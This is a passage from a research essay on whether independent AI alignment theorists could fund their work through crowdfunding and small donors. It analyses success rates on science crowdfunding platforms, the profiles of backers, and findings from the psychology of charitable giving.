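The calculation uses an odds ratio of 0.65 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the target, which corresponds to a target about 2.7 times as large. This ratio comes from a simpler version of the regression that leaves out updates, endorsements and other features of the campaign page.

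1. The new target is about 43 times the old one, and the natural logarithm of 43 is about 3.76.
2. Raising 0.65 to the power 3.76 gives about 0.20, so the odds fall to a fifth of their former level.
3. The starting odds of 0.92 become about 0.18.
4. Odds of 0.18 correspond to a chance of 0.18/1.18, or about 15%.

The chance drops to about 6% with the odds ratio of 0.50 from the fullest version. An endorsement from a well-known scientist would raise it to around 16%, if the odds ratio for endorsements holds at that scale. Dovetail's fellows cost much less, roughly $50,000 a year, and a target of that size has a 23% chance with the ratio of 0.65.

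These figures are extrapolated from correlations and should not be read as forecasts. Very few researchers on the site asked for close to $150,000, so the estimate depends on a pattern among much smaller projects holding at that size. Projects with large targets also differ from small ones in ways the study did not measure. And the one campaign with a $1 million target, Batten, succeeded.

Experiment's own planning figures give a second estimate, independent of the regression. At $25 to $100 a gift, raising $150,000 would take 1,500 to 6,000 backers. At one pledge per hundred visitors, the page would need 150,000 to 600,000 visitors. The researcher would have to raise the same amount again the following year.

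Larger targets attract more money, but pledges grow more slowly than the target. In the simpler version of the regression, doubling the target goes with about 56% more in pledges, so a researcher who asks for 43 times as much could expect about 11 times as much. If a request for $3,500 brings in exactly $3,500, a request for $150,000 would bring in about $39,000. That is enough for roughly three months' work, but the researcher would receive none of it under the all-or-nothing rule.

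A theorist could instead ask for one month's costs at a time, or use a platform that lets creators keep what they raise even if they miss their goal. Each campaign would be more likely to succeed if it asked for less. But running 43 campaigns of $3,500 would take up most of the year they were meant to pay for, and about half would fail.

### Campaigns about AI

Of four AI research campaigns on Experiment between 2013 and 2025, the closest to safety work was *Where AI breaks* (Álvarez Espejo, 2025). According to the project description, the plan was to create contradictions between two language models and measure where their reasoning broke down. The aim was to understand the models' limits, not to improve them. Álvarez Espejo sought a modest $5,500 and posted two updates while the campaign was open, but received no pledges.

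The other three campaigns had less to do with safety and did little better. *Can AI learn to see the world as we do?* (Azimov, 2025) raised $800 of $10,000 to test how well AI recognises objects in real-world videos. Ivković and Lužija Ivković (2025) raised $60 of $12,790 for a project on energy-saving AI modelled on the brain. *Can machine learning ace the toughest tests?* (Labarre, 2013) raised $257 of $9,000 from 12 backers at a time when AI was a much less familiar subject. Together the four campaigns raised about 3% of their combined goal.

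Four failed campaigns are too few to show that the subject puts backers off. All four had targets above the site's median. If only the size of the target mattered, each would have had about a 35% to 43% chance of success, and all four would fail about 15% of the time. The small sums they raised are stronger evidence than the failures themselves. They averaged $279, less than half of what the typical failed campaign on the site raised between 2012 and 2015.

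AI projects can also attract funding when they serve a more familiar purpose. Experiment's home page features William Atlas of the Wild Salmon Center, whose project led to a company that makes AI tools for fishery conservation. The project reached its target with only seven backers.

Alignment has done no better on other crowdfunding sites. *How to solve the problem of aligning AI models with human values?* (Lubac, 2023) sought €10,000 on wemakeit, a Swiss platform, to recruit a dozen researchers for a study. Contributors could have their names in a guestbook and listen in on the editors' video conference. Three people pledged a total of €45. The campaign ended in mid-2023, several months after ChatGPT had made AI front-page news.

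Sites for charities and for people already interested in AI safety are a somewhat better comparison, because their visitors need less persuading. Manifund also returns the money if a project misses its minimum. *Boundary-Mediated Models of LLM Hallucination and Alignment* (McCallion, 2025) sought at least $40,000 there, with a goal of $75,000, for theoretical work on why language models fail in predictable ways. With 35 days left, it had raised $0. On the donation site Every.org, *Launching "The Fund for AI Safety"* sought money for projects to reduce extinction risk from AI and had raised $120.

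AI Safety Camp has done much better on the same site, raising $20,000 towards a goal of $110,000. Its page has most of the features that predicted success on Experiment, including a warm endorsement from the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, and it also offers matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The camp is also an established programme. So abstract safety work can raise money from individuals, but the best of these results came from an organisation that donors were likely to know already.

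### Closed platforms and new sponsors

Few science crowdfunding sites have grown large, and some have closed. Sauermann and colleagues list twelve examples that opened between 2008 and 2017. By January 2018, three had closed: Petridish, an independent site that had hosted 32 projects, and the platforms run by Cancer Research UK and the Georgia Institute of Technology. Experiment, the largest, had hosted 1,820 projects by then, and the next largest, Germany's Science Starter, had hosted 122.

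Small campaigns bring a crowdfunding platform little revenue. At a fee of 5%, the $4.37 million raised on Experiment in its first three years would have earned the company less than $220,000, more than half of it from the Batten campaign. The World Economic Forum's *How can crowdfunding help science?* (2015) reports that investors had put about $2.5 million into the company. To earn even $100,000 a year from a 5% fee, a site would need $2 million a year in successful campaigns.

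Crowdfunding sites can raise more per project by being selective. Lab Manager's *A Look at Science-Specific Crowdfunding Sites* reports that Crowd.Science, which accepted only what it considered high-quality projects from reputable people or institutions, had attracted £0.7 million in pledges for 30 projects. The average, about £23,000, is far more than a typical campaign on Experiment raises. But a site this selective has little to offer an independent theorist without a reputation.

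The most recent public totals for Experiment are in *Experiment*, an undated profile by Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed the company. It lists $9 million in pledges from 47,000 people to 900 projects, a success rate of 46%, and a team of one. Experiment had hosted 1,820 projects by January 2018, and 46% of those would be about 840, so the figures probably date from soon after that and the total is now likely to be higher. The $9 million reported is less than the $10 million that Coefficient Giving approved as a first payment for Jacob Tsimerman's new institute.

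Since 2021, Experiment has increasingly turned to sponsors. In its early days, according to Crowdfund Insider, co-founder Cindy Wu told reporters that almost all its donors were individuals. Experiment now describes itself as "more than a crowdfunding platform" and promotes grant programmes alongside campaigns. The Experiment Foundation, a separate non-profit, runs these programmes on the site with foundations, companies and individual donors.

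David Lang, who runs the foundation, describes one version of the idea in *Science Angels*. Foundations and companies supply the money, and each chosen scientist gets $50,000 to $100,000 to distribute among projects on the site within a year. Lang expected a budget of $100,000 to produce $250,000 to $500,000 of funded research, because a grant would often cover only part of a project's target and the crowd would supply the rest. Researchers receive none of the money, including the grant, until their project reaches its target.

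The foundation had made about 250 grants in three years, most under $10,000, according to Lang's *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation* (2024). The work took one half-time member of staff, Lang, and a few dozen of these scientists. Lang thought the foundation might soon make more grants each year than the NSF's programme for early-stage exploratory research, although the NSF's grants are much larger. By 2026 the foundation's profile on Experiment listed 304 backed projects, which is slower growth than Lang hoped for, unless some of its grants appear under other names.

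Sponsors' current share of Experiment's funding is hard to calculate, but the backer counts suggest that it is substantial. The home page quotes twelve researchers and gives the number of backers each one had. Nine had fewer than 49, the minimum that Experiment once predicted for a target of $4,850, and four had seven or fewer. Seven people giving $25 to $100 each cannot raise several thousand dollars, so those four projects had either very low targets or at least one large contributor. Experiment chose these researchers to advertise the site, so they may not be typical.

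Sponsors have kept the site's earlier preference for research on living things. The projects on the Experiment Foundation's profile are about isopods (a group that includes woodlice), ticks, fungi, the diet of polar bears and a visual test for schizophrenia, with targets from $500 to $10,000. The foundation's programmes include $50,000 for plant biology and $75,000 for monitoring marine protected areas. Another, *The Range Storytelling Science Fund*, is for scientists who want to engage the public in their work, so an appealing story can help win money from sponsors as well as from the crowd.

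A sponsor could open a similar programme for agent foundations, and a theorist would then need to convince one knowledgeable scientist instead of thousands of strangers. At Dovetail's rate, a $10,000 grant would pay for about ten weeks of work. But the sponsor would choose the subject, and the work would stop if the sponsor lost interest.

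## Who the backers are and how they judge research

Experiment assumes that about one visitor in a hundred will pledge, but the researcher has to find the visitors. The #SciFund Challenge produced the most detailed figures on how scientists do this. In three rounds between November 2011 and December 2012, 159 scientists ran campaigns on RocketHub, a general crowdfunding site. The organisers gave them a month of training, launched all the projects in a round together, and combined the site's visit and donation logs with a survey of the participants.

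*To Crowdfund Research, Scientists Must Build an Audience for Their Work* (Byrnes, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2014) reports that 3,904 donors gave $252,811, or about $1,590 per project. Only 37% of the projects reached their targets, though the scientists kept the money either way. The success rate rose from 20% in the first round to 44% in the second, mostly because the organisers told scientists to ask for less. The median target fell from $3,500 to $2,000, while the median project raised a little over $1,000 in both rounds.

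### From an audience to money

Byrnes and colleagues estimated each link between a scientist's outreach and the money separately. These are their results for the second and third rounds, when the survey measured outreach more precisely:

- Each person the scientist e-mailed went with 1.72 more views of the project page, and each press contact with about 93.
- A tweet brought roughly one view for every 75 followers the scientist had.
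- Every 56 views brought one more donor, until the project reached its target.
- Each donor added $57.

A scientist who e-mails 100 people can therefore expect about 172 views, three donors and $177. One press contact brings in about $95. To raise $50,000, roughly a year's pay at Dovetail's rate, a theorist would need about 880 donors and 49,000 views, which would take about 28,000 e-mails or more than 500 press contacts. Nobody in #SciFund attempted outreach on that scale, and no project raised more than $10,171.

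The estimates are correlations. Scientists with appealing projects may find it easier to approach journalists, for example, so the press estimate may include some of the effect of the project's appeal. Some estimates also changed between rounds. In the first round, a project needed 108 views for each donor, about twice as many as later. Scientists who blogged more often in that round also had more Twitter followers, but this link disappeared afterwards, perhaps because the earliest participants had been blogging for longer. Only the estimated value of a donor stayed almost the same, at $54 in the first round and $57 later.

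When the organisers asked participants what had helped, 36% mentioned gifts from family and friends and another 36% mentioned their personal networks. Only 7% mentioned the social relevance of the project.

### Friends, scientists and patients

Later research on backers fits the participants' impressions. *Engaging the public or asking your friends* (Hase, Schäfer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 576 backers of 34 science projects on wemakeit, the Swiss platform where Lubac's alignment campaign raised €45. It matched each backer's answers to the amount that person had given.

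| | Backers of science projects | Swiss population |
|---|---|---|
| University-level or other tertiary degree | 73% | 45% |
| Net income above CHF 7,000 a month | 42% | 24% |
| Works as a scientist | 34% | 8% |
| Gives more than CHF 300 a year to good causes | 66% | 36% |
| Has backed a non-scientific crowdfunding project | 59% | 7% |

About 45% of the backers Hase and colleagues surveyed knew the people running the project, and they gave 28% more than the others. Backers also gave more when they saw a personal story behind the project. Their opinion of its scientific quality was unrelated to how much they gave, but the evidence for this is limited because nearly all of them thought well of the science and the researchers had no data on visitors who read a page and left. Only 13% of the backers contacted replied, and friends of the people running the project may have been more willing to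 answer.

A campaign for basic research attracted similar donors. In late 2012 Ethan Perlstein, a biologist whose Princeton fellowship was running out, asked the public to help find out where amphetamines collect inside mouse brain cells. Perlstein (2013), in *Anatomy of the Crowd4Discovery crowdfunding campaign*, reports raising $25,460 from 390 donors in 15 countries and estimates that 60% of them came from the team leader's social networks. Among donors who answered an informal survey, 52% were scientists, researchers or trainees, and people in computing and internet technology were among the next largest groups. Most said they gave because they wanted to see alternative ways of funding science, and they were not expecting a treatment.

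The median gift was $25, but the 63% of donors who gave less than $50 supplied only 21% of the target, while the 7% who gave $200 or more supplied 35%. Perlstein spent several hours a day on the campaign for 52 days, commissioned a professional video, and got coverage in *Wired* and *The Economist*. The money raised would have funded Perlstein's former laboratory for about six weeks.

Patients and their families gave the most of any identifiable group to HORAO, a Swiss project to make nerve fibres visible during operations so that surgeons can distinguish a brain tumour from healthy tissue. *Exploring Novel Funding Strategies for Innovative Medical Research* (Schucht, Roccaro-Waldmeyer and colleagues, 2020) reports that the campaign raised CHF 69,109 from 235 donors, when a Swiss franc was worth about a dollar. That total includes CHF 10,000 that a foundation added when the campaign reached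 its target of CHF 50,000. Patients and their relatives gave 30% of the rest, friends and family of the team gave 16%, and colleagues gave 10%. The remainder came from donors who were anonymous or had no known connection to the team.

The median gift from patients and relatives was CHF 200, four times the median from anonymous donors. The surgeons had chosen not to approach patients, in case anyone feared that refusing would affect their treatment. Without these families' gifts, and with all other gifts unchanged, the campaign would have raised about CHF 41,000. It would have missed its target and would not have received the foundation's money.

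Strangers cost far more to reach. The newspaper *20 Minuten* featured the project on its website for a week free of charge, and readers viewed the article 25,911 times. Schucht and colleagues calculate that every 368 clicks produced one extra gift, which averaged CHF 61. At that rate the article raised around CHF 4,300, while an advertiser would have paid about CHF 20,000 for the space.

### What strangers look for in a proposal

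If most backers come through friends or a personal connection to the problem, their gifts show little about how the public judges research. Franzoni, Sauermann and Di Marco therefore paid strangers to read real proposals. Franzoni, Sauermann and Di Marco, in *When Citizens Judge Science*, an early version of a paper that appeared in the journal *Research Policy* in 2025, analyse 2,350 evaluations by Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each participant evaluated one of four projects then raising money on Experiment:

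- whether sexual orientation is related to economic preferences, which might help explain wage gaps
- how rabies and otter behaviour contribute to conflict between otters and people in Florida
- a search for drugs against Covid-19
- whether bacterial DNA could trigger Alzheimer's disease

Participants scored the project's social impact, its scientific merit and the team's ability from 1 to 5. They then said whether the project should receive funding, on a scale from "Absolutely not!" to "Absolutely yes!" This recommendation cost them nothing. Finally, they received a bonus, usually $1, which they could keep or give to the project. The researchers added money to each gift. Participants were paid under $2 for the whole task, so the bonus was substantial to them.

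Overall, 39% gave the bonus away. Of those who had recommended funding, 52% did.

The table compares the factors associated with a stronger recommendation to those associated with a donation. The figures for the three scores correspond to an increase of one standard deviation, or roughly one point on the scale.

| | Recommendation (odds ratio) | Donation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score for social impact | 2.1 | +7.0 |
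| Higher score for scientific merit | 2.6 | +6.7 |
| Higher score for the team | 1.8 | +2.9 |
| Personal experience of the problem | 1.3 | +4.5 |
| Graduate degree (compared with high school or less) | 0.9 (no clear relationship) | +11.6 |
| Household income of $76,000–$100,000 (compared with $25,000 or less) | 1.1 (no clear relationship) | +10.4 |

People with less education and lower incomes recommended projects about as readily as others but were much less likely to donate. People in households earning over $100,000, however, gave somewhat weaker recommendations. Among participants with low income and low education, 14% gave a project the strongest possible recommendation but kept the bonus, compared with 7% of those with high income and high education. A crowdfunding site therefore records the preferences of better-off people, even when taking part costs a dollar. Support for research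 can be much wider when people aren't asked to donate. Capozza, Srinivasan and Toma, in *Science by Consensus*, found that most Americans want the government to spend more on research and development.

Among people who had recommended a project equally strongly, those who rated its social impact higher were more likely to donate, but their scores for its merit and team made no further difference. The merit scores reflect a lay reader's impression of the science, which may have little to do with a researcher's record.

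When participants explained their scores for social impact, about three-quarters wrote about the problem, such as how many people it affects. Only 19% mentioned anything to do with scientific merit, and about 1% mentioned the team. Participants were willing to support a project that seemed important even if they thought the science or the team was weak. A few considered whether the work would produce results. One wrote of the Alzheimer's project, "The impact is potentially large but it's also down the road."

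To measure personal experience, the researchers asked, for example, whether participants knew someone with Alzheimer's or lived in Florida. The early version of the paper found that such people gave more support. They also rated the project's social impact higher on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. According to a press release from ESMT Berlin (2025), Sauermann's business school, the published version concluded that these people rate the impact higher, which might reflect self-interest or wishful thinking.

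ESMT Berlin's *How public judgment is redirecting research priorities* (2025) reports that people deciding whether to donate gave social impact more weight than merit for a medical proposal, but less weight than merit for a social science proposal. None of the four projects was in mathematics or computing, so the results can only suggest how strangers would treat a theory of AI agents.

### Who might back abstract safety work

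Abstract safety work has no patients whose families might donate. A powerful AI system that escapes human control could harm anyone, but nobody has a relative who has already been harmed by one, whereas many people know someone with Alzheimer's. The work also has no local site to attract nearby donors, while at least 82% of the money for HORAO came from Switzerland. Theorists' friends tend to work in the same small field, and many of them need grants themselves.

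These disadvantages matter more for finding an audience than for persuading it. In the experiment by Franzoni and colleagues, participants with no personal experience of the problem still donated about 37% of the time, only slightly less often than the whole group. But they were paid to read. Patients and their relatives find a campaign without advertising, as they did with HORAO, and give several times as much as strangers do. A theorist has no such group to draw on and has to find a substitute.

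The most promising substitutes are people who work in technology. Backers of science are typically well educated and well paid, and many are scientists themselves. The same is broadly true of AI company staff. Perlstein's donors included many people from computing, although the project was about mouse brains. But this group already gives to pro-safety political campaigns, and its wealth depends heavily on AI shares.

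Lay donors might judge some research more generously than specialists do. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate areas of AI reliability and security research by importance and by how much progress two years and $10 million could bring. They considered eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it has learned but does not report, highly important but not tractable with that much time and money. A donor who thinks mainly about the importance of the problem would not be put off by its difficulty. Most Americans already say they are worried about AI, so a theorist may not have to convince them that the problem is serious.

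The theorist does have to make the project clear. Participants in the experiment rated how well they understood what the researchers planned to do, and each extra point out of five was associated with a 10.5 percentage point higher donation rate, more than twice the difference for personal experience. People who found a project clearer also rated its merit higher. Part of this may come from participants who give everything high marks. Even so, a page about infra-Bayesianism is likely to confuse readers, and they may take their confusion as a sign of poor science.

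One way around this is for specialists to judge the science and the public to judge its value. The Social Science Research Council (SSRC) did this with economics projects whose NSF grants had been paused or ended. *The Economic Research Rescue Fund* (SSRC, 2026) explains that every project had already passed the NSF's peer review, so a panel of nine citizens could focus on the public benefit of the eleven applications it received. The researchers wrote summaries for non-experts. A similar panel could consider alignment research without having to check proofs. Project choices would then depend less on a few grantmakers, but someone else would still have to supply the money.

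### Perhaps researchers seldom ask

A simpler explanation for the shortage of small gifts is that safety researchers hardly ever ask the public for money. In 2013 Perlstein remarked that 99% of scientists were "0% crowdfunded". The subjects on crowdfunding sites also depend on who gets invited. Of the 159 #SciFund projects, 100 were in ecology or conservation, three in computer science and two in applied mathematics. Byrnes and colleagues attribute this mix to the organisers' professional networks. They add that projects on unpopular subjects, including statistics and little-known invertebrates, also succeeded.

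Safety researchers have good reasons not to crowdfund. Perlstein plausibly spent three hours a day on it for 52 days, which comes to about four working weeks. Someone who can apply to Coefficient Giving would usually do better to write an application. But the effort could be worthwhile for an independent theorist whom the large funders have turned down. The $25,460 that would have funded Perlstein's laboratory for six weeks would pay a Dovetail fellow for six months.

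The few people who have tried to crowdfund this kind of research attracted almost no backers. Álvarez Espejo's campaign about contradictions between language models received no pledges, and Lubac's had three backers. By the #SciFund estimates, a scientist who contacted nobody would still have had about 570 page views and 17 donors. The #SciFund projects benefited from training and shared publicity, so the comparison is unfair to people working alone, but lack of effort seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

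Page views would help separate the two explanations. If several hundred people visited Lubac's page and three gave, the subject or the writing probably put them off. If only thirty visited, almost nobody had heard of the campaign, and three gifts would be a very good result. A fairer test would train twenty theorists the way #SciFund trained its scientists, and record their e-mails, visitors and donors.

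Failure to ask probably explains much of the difference between raising nothing and raising a thousand dollars. It explains much less of the difference between a thousand dollars and a salary, which few scientists in any field have raised by crowdfunding. If a hundred theorists each did as well as the average #SciFund project, they would raise $159,000 in total, enough for about three fellows at Dovetail's rate. If they all did as well as Perlstein, they could pay for about fifty, but the hundredth campaign is unlikely to be covered in *The Economist*, as Perlstein's was.

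## Why distant and statistical harms draw few donations

When a crowdfunding campaign fails, it is hard to know whether people disliked the cause or never saw the page. In an experiment, every participant sees the request. *Sure-thing vs. probabilistic charitable giving* (Schoenegger and Costa-Gomes, 2022) reports an experiment that used real money and included MIRI, the alignment research group, among its charities.

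The researchers recruited 1,506 people chosen to match the British population and kept the 1,245 who passed checks on attention and understanding. Each participant earned 75p for filling in surveys and could give any part of it to one of two charities. One charity in each pair supplied malaria nets, deworming drugs or cash to poor people, all of which are likely to work. The other tried to prevent nuclear war, epidemics or, in MIRI's case, disasters caused by AI, and nobody can say with confidence how likely a gift to such a charity is to make a difference.

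About 36% of participants gave something. Of these donors, 85% chose the safer bet and 15% the long shot. Later, each participant saw only one of the six charities, picked at random, and could give it money earned in two further tasks. Without a rival on the page, the long shots did better:

| | Share who gave | Average gift | Raised per person asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 36.3% | 26.6p | 9.6p |
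| Long shot | 22.8% | 20.6p | 4.7p |

A charity that raises half as much per person asked as the Against Malaria Foundation has a real handicap, but one far too small to explain why alignment campaigns raise almost nothing. The experiment removed some of the usual obstacles, though. Participants had only pence at stake, and they didn't have to judge the research themselves because the researchers told them that Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective giving, recommended all six charities.

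The charities in the comparison also differ in more than their odds of success, since nets and cash help poor people now. Participants' attitudes to risk, optimism, empathy and skill with numbers barely predicted which kind of charity they chose. Their opinion of the charity was a better predictor, and people who gave to one with long odds tended to think it would have an impact. In a separate survey, 101 people rated the chance that each charity's work would succeed. MIRI scored 4.2 out of 10 and the Against Malaria Foundation 7.4.

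### One child or many

The most famous explanation for this kind of gap is the identifiable victim effect, a tendency to give more to a particular person than to people described by statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid 121 people on an American campus $5 each to complete a survey, then handed them a letter from Save the Children. Some letters described and pictured Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing hunger in Mali. Others gave figures, such as the three million children short of food in Malawi. People who read about Rokia gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read the figures.

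Half the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. In this group, the average gift to Rokia was $1.36, while the gift to the statistical victims barely changed, at $1.26. In another experiment, adding the statistics to Rokia's story cut the average gift from $2.38 to $1.43. Small and colleagues concluded that careful thought reduces sympathy for an individual victim but doesn't create sympathy for statistical victims. That would make it harder to raise donations for AI safety, whose supporters usually argue from probabilities and large numbers.

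But the first experiment had only about thirty people in each group, and later evidence has been much less favourable. Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 results and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, which accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in how people respond. The effect was most reliable for a photograph of a single poor child who bore little responsibility for the situation. When Maier and colleagues (2024) corrected the same results for publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer positive findings, the correlation fell to 0.002.

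Maier and colleagues also ran their own version of the Rokia experiment and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists the result as a failed replication. Lesner and Rasmussen (2014) sent letters to 25,797 previous donors to a Danish charity. Those who read about one identified person did not give significantly more than those who read about a group in need. In the experiments reported in *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, identifying the victims changed people's feelings but did not reliably change how much they were willing to give.

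So the lack of a named victim probably does little by itself to reduce donations to an alignment campaign. The Gray family's campaign succeeded with a named child, but the parents' effort may have mattered more than Charlotte's photograph. The experiments change only the wording of an appeal, so they do not measure the effect of a sick child's parents spending months asking everyone they know.

A subtler version of the effect applies better to AI risk. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, raised money for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses for poor families. They told some people that the charity had already chosen a family and others that it would choose one later. Neither group learned anything about the family, but people gave more when it had already been chosen. The victims of any future AI disaster are also undetermined, and some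 may not have been born. The failed replications tested faces and names, so they do not settle whether this finding is sound.

### The birds in the oil ponds

People may also respond too little to the number of victims. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* (Dickert, Kleber and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a separate effect with its own psychological causes.

In the standard example, a survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much their household would pay to cover waste-oil ponds in which migrating birds were drowning. Different groups read that the covers would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. If people value lives this way, a campaigner gains almost nothing by showing that a danger threatens a hundred times as many people.

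Critics objected to the questionnaire's wording, which also gave the share of the bird population at stake as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%". A reader who looked at the percentages would have seen three nearly identical problems. Carson (1997) reviewed similar surveys and listed more than thirty in which people offered more for a larger benefit. They seldom offered ten times as much for ten times the benefit, but the flat response to the birds was unusual.

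Experiments on charity are similarly mixed. *Helping one or helping many*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people tend to help less as the number of victims grows. But when researchers repeated a well-known Israeli study with 1,835 Americans, participants offered about as much to one sick child as to eight. *The elusive power of the individual victim* also reports no difference between appeals about one victim and about many.

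The way a fundraiser words a request can make donors give more weight to the number of people in need. In a technique called unit asking, the fundraiser first asks how much a person would give to help one child, then how much they would give to help the whole group. This raised the amounts people offered in the experiments on victim identifiability, whether or not the children's names and faces were shown. However, the technique works by multiplying a sum that people already want to give to one child, and a theorist has no equivalent unit to offer donors.

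### What the money will do

Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines (2013) suspected that people's response to Rokia's story reflected a broader preference for tangible information. In three experiments they described the work of aid charities such as Oxfam in either specific or general terms, and people gave more after reading the specific version. This was partly because the details made them feel their gift would have an impact, and the effect did not require sympathy.

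This explanation applies to research better than the identifiable victim effect does, because a researcher can be specific without having a victim to describe. It also agrees with the finding by Franzoni and colleagues that people who understood a research plan more clearly were more likely to donate to it. But Cryder and colleagues studied details like a delivery of drinking water, which readers immediately recognise as useful. Telling the same readers that $500 will pay for three days' work on an approximate internal model theorem is also specific, but it may only show them how little they know about why the theorem matters.

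A related problem is that successful prevention leaves nothing to see. The best evidence comes from elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared county-level votes in American presidential elections with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster but not for spending on preparation, although the researchers estimated that a dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. This is only indirect evidence about giving, because the study examined voters rather than donors and because counties that receive relief differ from their neighbours in other ways.

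Donors do support some kinds of prevention. The Against Malaria Foundation, which funds mosquito nets, was among the safer bets that most British donors preferred. Malaria kills people every year, so donors can compare villages with nets to villages without them. They can't make that comparison for an event that has never happened, which may be why preventing such events draws less support.

### Paying for salaries and offices

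Dislike of overhead, the money a charity spends on administration and fundraising, has some of the strongest experimental support. Gneezy, Keenan and Gneezy (2014) sent letters to 40,000 Americans on behalf of an education charity that had a $10,000 gift from a private donor to use as an incentive. They divided the addresses into four equal groups:

| What the letter said about the $10,000 | Raised from 10,000 letters |
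|---|---|
| Nothing | $8,040 |
| It would match gifts dollar for dollar | $12,210 |
| It had already gone to the project | $13,220 |
| It would cover the overhead, so every new dollar went to the project | $23,120 |

Using the $10,000 to cover overhead raised about $15,000 more than a plain letter did, and it was the only use of the money that brought in more than it cost.

Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, found the same preference among 1,403 Americans who divided imaginary donations. Participants favoured charities with lower overheads even when both charities did equal good with the same money. They also favoured a charity whose overheads another donor had covered. The differences were 0.70 and 0.60 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology. A separate team had already replicated Gneezy and colleagues' main finding as part of a project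 that repeated many published experiments.

A large alignment organisation could copy the most successful letter if a foundation paid for its office and accounting and the public's gifts went to research. The method would help an independent theorist much less. Rapoport's budget was nearly all living costs. These costs are what it takes to do the research, but donors may regard them as overhead. If a foundation covered them, the public would have almost nothing left to fund.

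### How people judge extinction

Some catastrophic risk researchers think the main reason to care about these risks is that human extinction would also destroy humanity's whole future. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether the public agrees. They adapted philosopher Derek Parfit's thought experiment comparing three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was far greater than the difference between the first and second, because humanity can recover from anything short of extinction.

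Of the participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23% in Britain and 19% in the United States thought that going from 80% of people killed to 100% was worse than going from none to 80%. A short text about the long-term consequences raised these figures to 50% and 39%, and describing a future without war or depression raised them to 77% and 67%. More people also judged extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras, which suggests that concern for the people killed draws attention away from later generations.

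This finding replicated in a second country within the same project, and the differences are large. But its importance for donations is easy to exaggerate, because a donor does not need to share Parfit's view of the future to support work on AI. A disaster that killed 80% of humanity would be reason enough to pay for prevention, and 78% of Americans in the same research called extinction bad.

People's priorities may affect their donations more than their moral judgements do. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to rank eight issues as priorities for society. Reducing the risk of extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness and, narrowly, law and order. Car crashes, a familiar statistical harm, came last.

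The median American estimated a 5% chance of extinction this century, close to the median estimate of specialists, so disbelief does not explain the low ranking. When Coleman and colleagues asked how high the chance would have to be before extinction became society's top priority, the median answer was 30%.

The researchers then tried two ways of changing people's minds. In one experiment, participants first said how likely a threat to a city of a million people would have to be to deserve top priority. Their median threshold for human extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% among people who had not done the exercise, but their priorities stayed the same. In the other, participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. They put the chance of extinction at 5%, compared with 12% in the untrained group, but the two groups' priorities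 did not differ.

Coleman and colleagues measured opinions rather than donations, but one of their side questions is directly relevant to giving. They asked how much different groups could do to reduce the risk, on a scale from 1 to 7. Governments scored 5.8, non-profit organisations 3.9 and ordinary citizens 3.0. Someone who holds this view has a much stronger reason to write to a politician than to send $50 to a research group.

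*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. The team, most of whom work for advocacy or campaign organisations, argue that existential risk did badly partly because reminders of death make people defensive. That part of their explanation is doubtful, because Klein and colleagues (2022) had 21 laboratories repeat a classic experiment on reminders of death and found no effect.

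The ranking of the messages could be right even if the theory behind it is wrong. But the ranking concerns civic action rather than donations, and fundraisers would find it awkward to use, because a charity that raised money by warning about children and chatbots could hardly justify spending it on theoretical research such as infra-Bayesianism.

### The Ice Bucket Challenge

In 2014, millions of people filmed themselves tipping iced water over their heads and challenged their friends to do the same or donate. The campaign raised money to fight amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Between 29 July and 29 August, the ALS Association, an American charity, received $100.9 million, compared with $2.8 million in the same period of 2013. It counted more than three million new donors, so the average gift was below $34.

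Small donors can therefore match a large funder, at least for a month. The sum is more than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety work in 2025.

People who had given for the sake of a joke with friends also funded risky research that few of them could have assessed, because the association's staff chose the projects. The association eventually raised $115 million from the challenge and set aside $77 million of it for research. One grant went to an international genetics project that linked the gene NEK1 to the disease in 2016. Another helped to develop a drug, Relyvrio, which American regulators approved in 2022 and the manufacturer withdrew in 2024 after a larger trial failed.

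Van der Linden (2017), a psychologist who studies this kind of "viral altruism", reports that a repeat of the challenge in 2015 raised less than 1% of the original sum. The attention had faded within a year, and mostly the unspent money remained. This suggests that a charity should treat such a windfall as an endowment. At Dovetail's rate, $77 million would pay about 150 fellows for ten years.

No fundraiser can plan on a success like the Ice Bucket Challenge. ALS had a charity ready to receive the money, and well-known patients such as Pete Frates, a former college baseball player, helped to spread the challenge. The videos often barely mentioned the disease, which is mildly encouraging for an abstract cause, since three million people gave without needing to picture the research.

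### Matching and splitting gifts

Many charities try to raise more money by offering to match donations. Karlan and List (2007) tested this with letters to 50,083 previous donors to a liberal political organisation in the United States. The offer of a match increased the share who gave from 1.8% to 2.2%, and the money raised per letter by 19%. Offering $2 or $3 for every dollar worked no better than offering $1.

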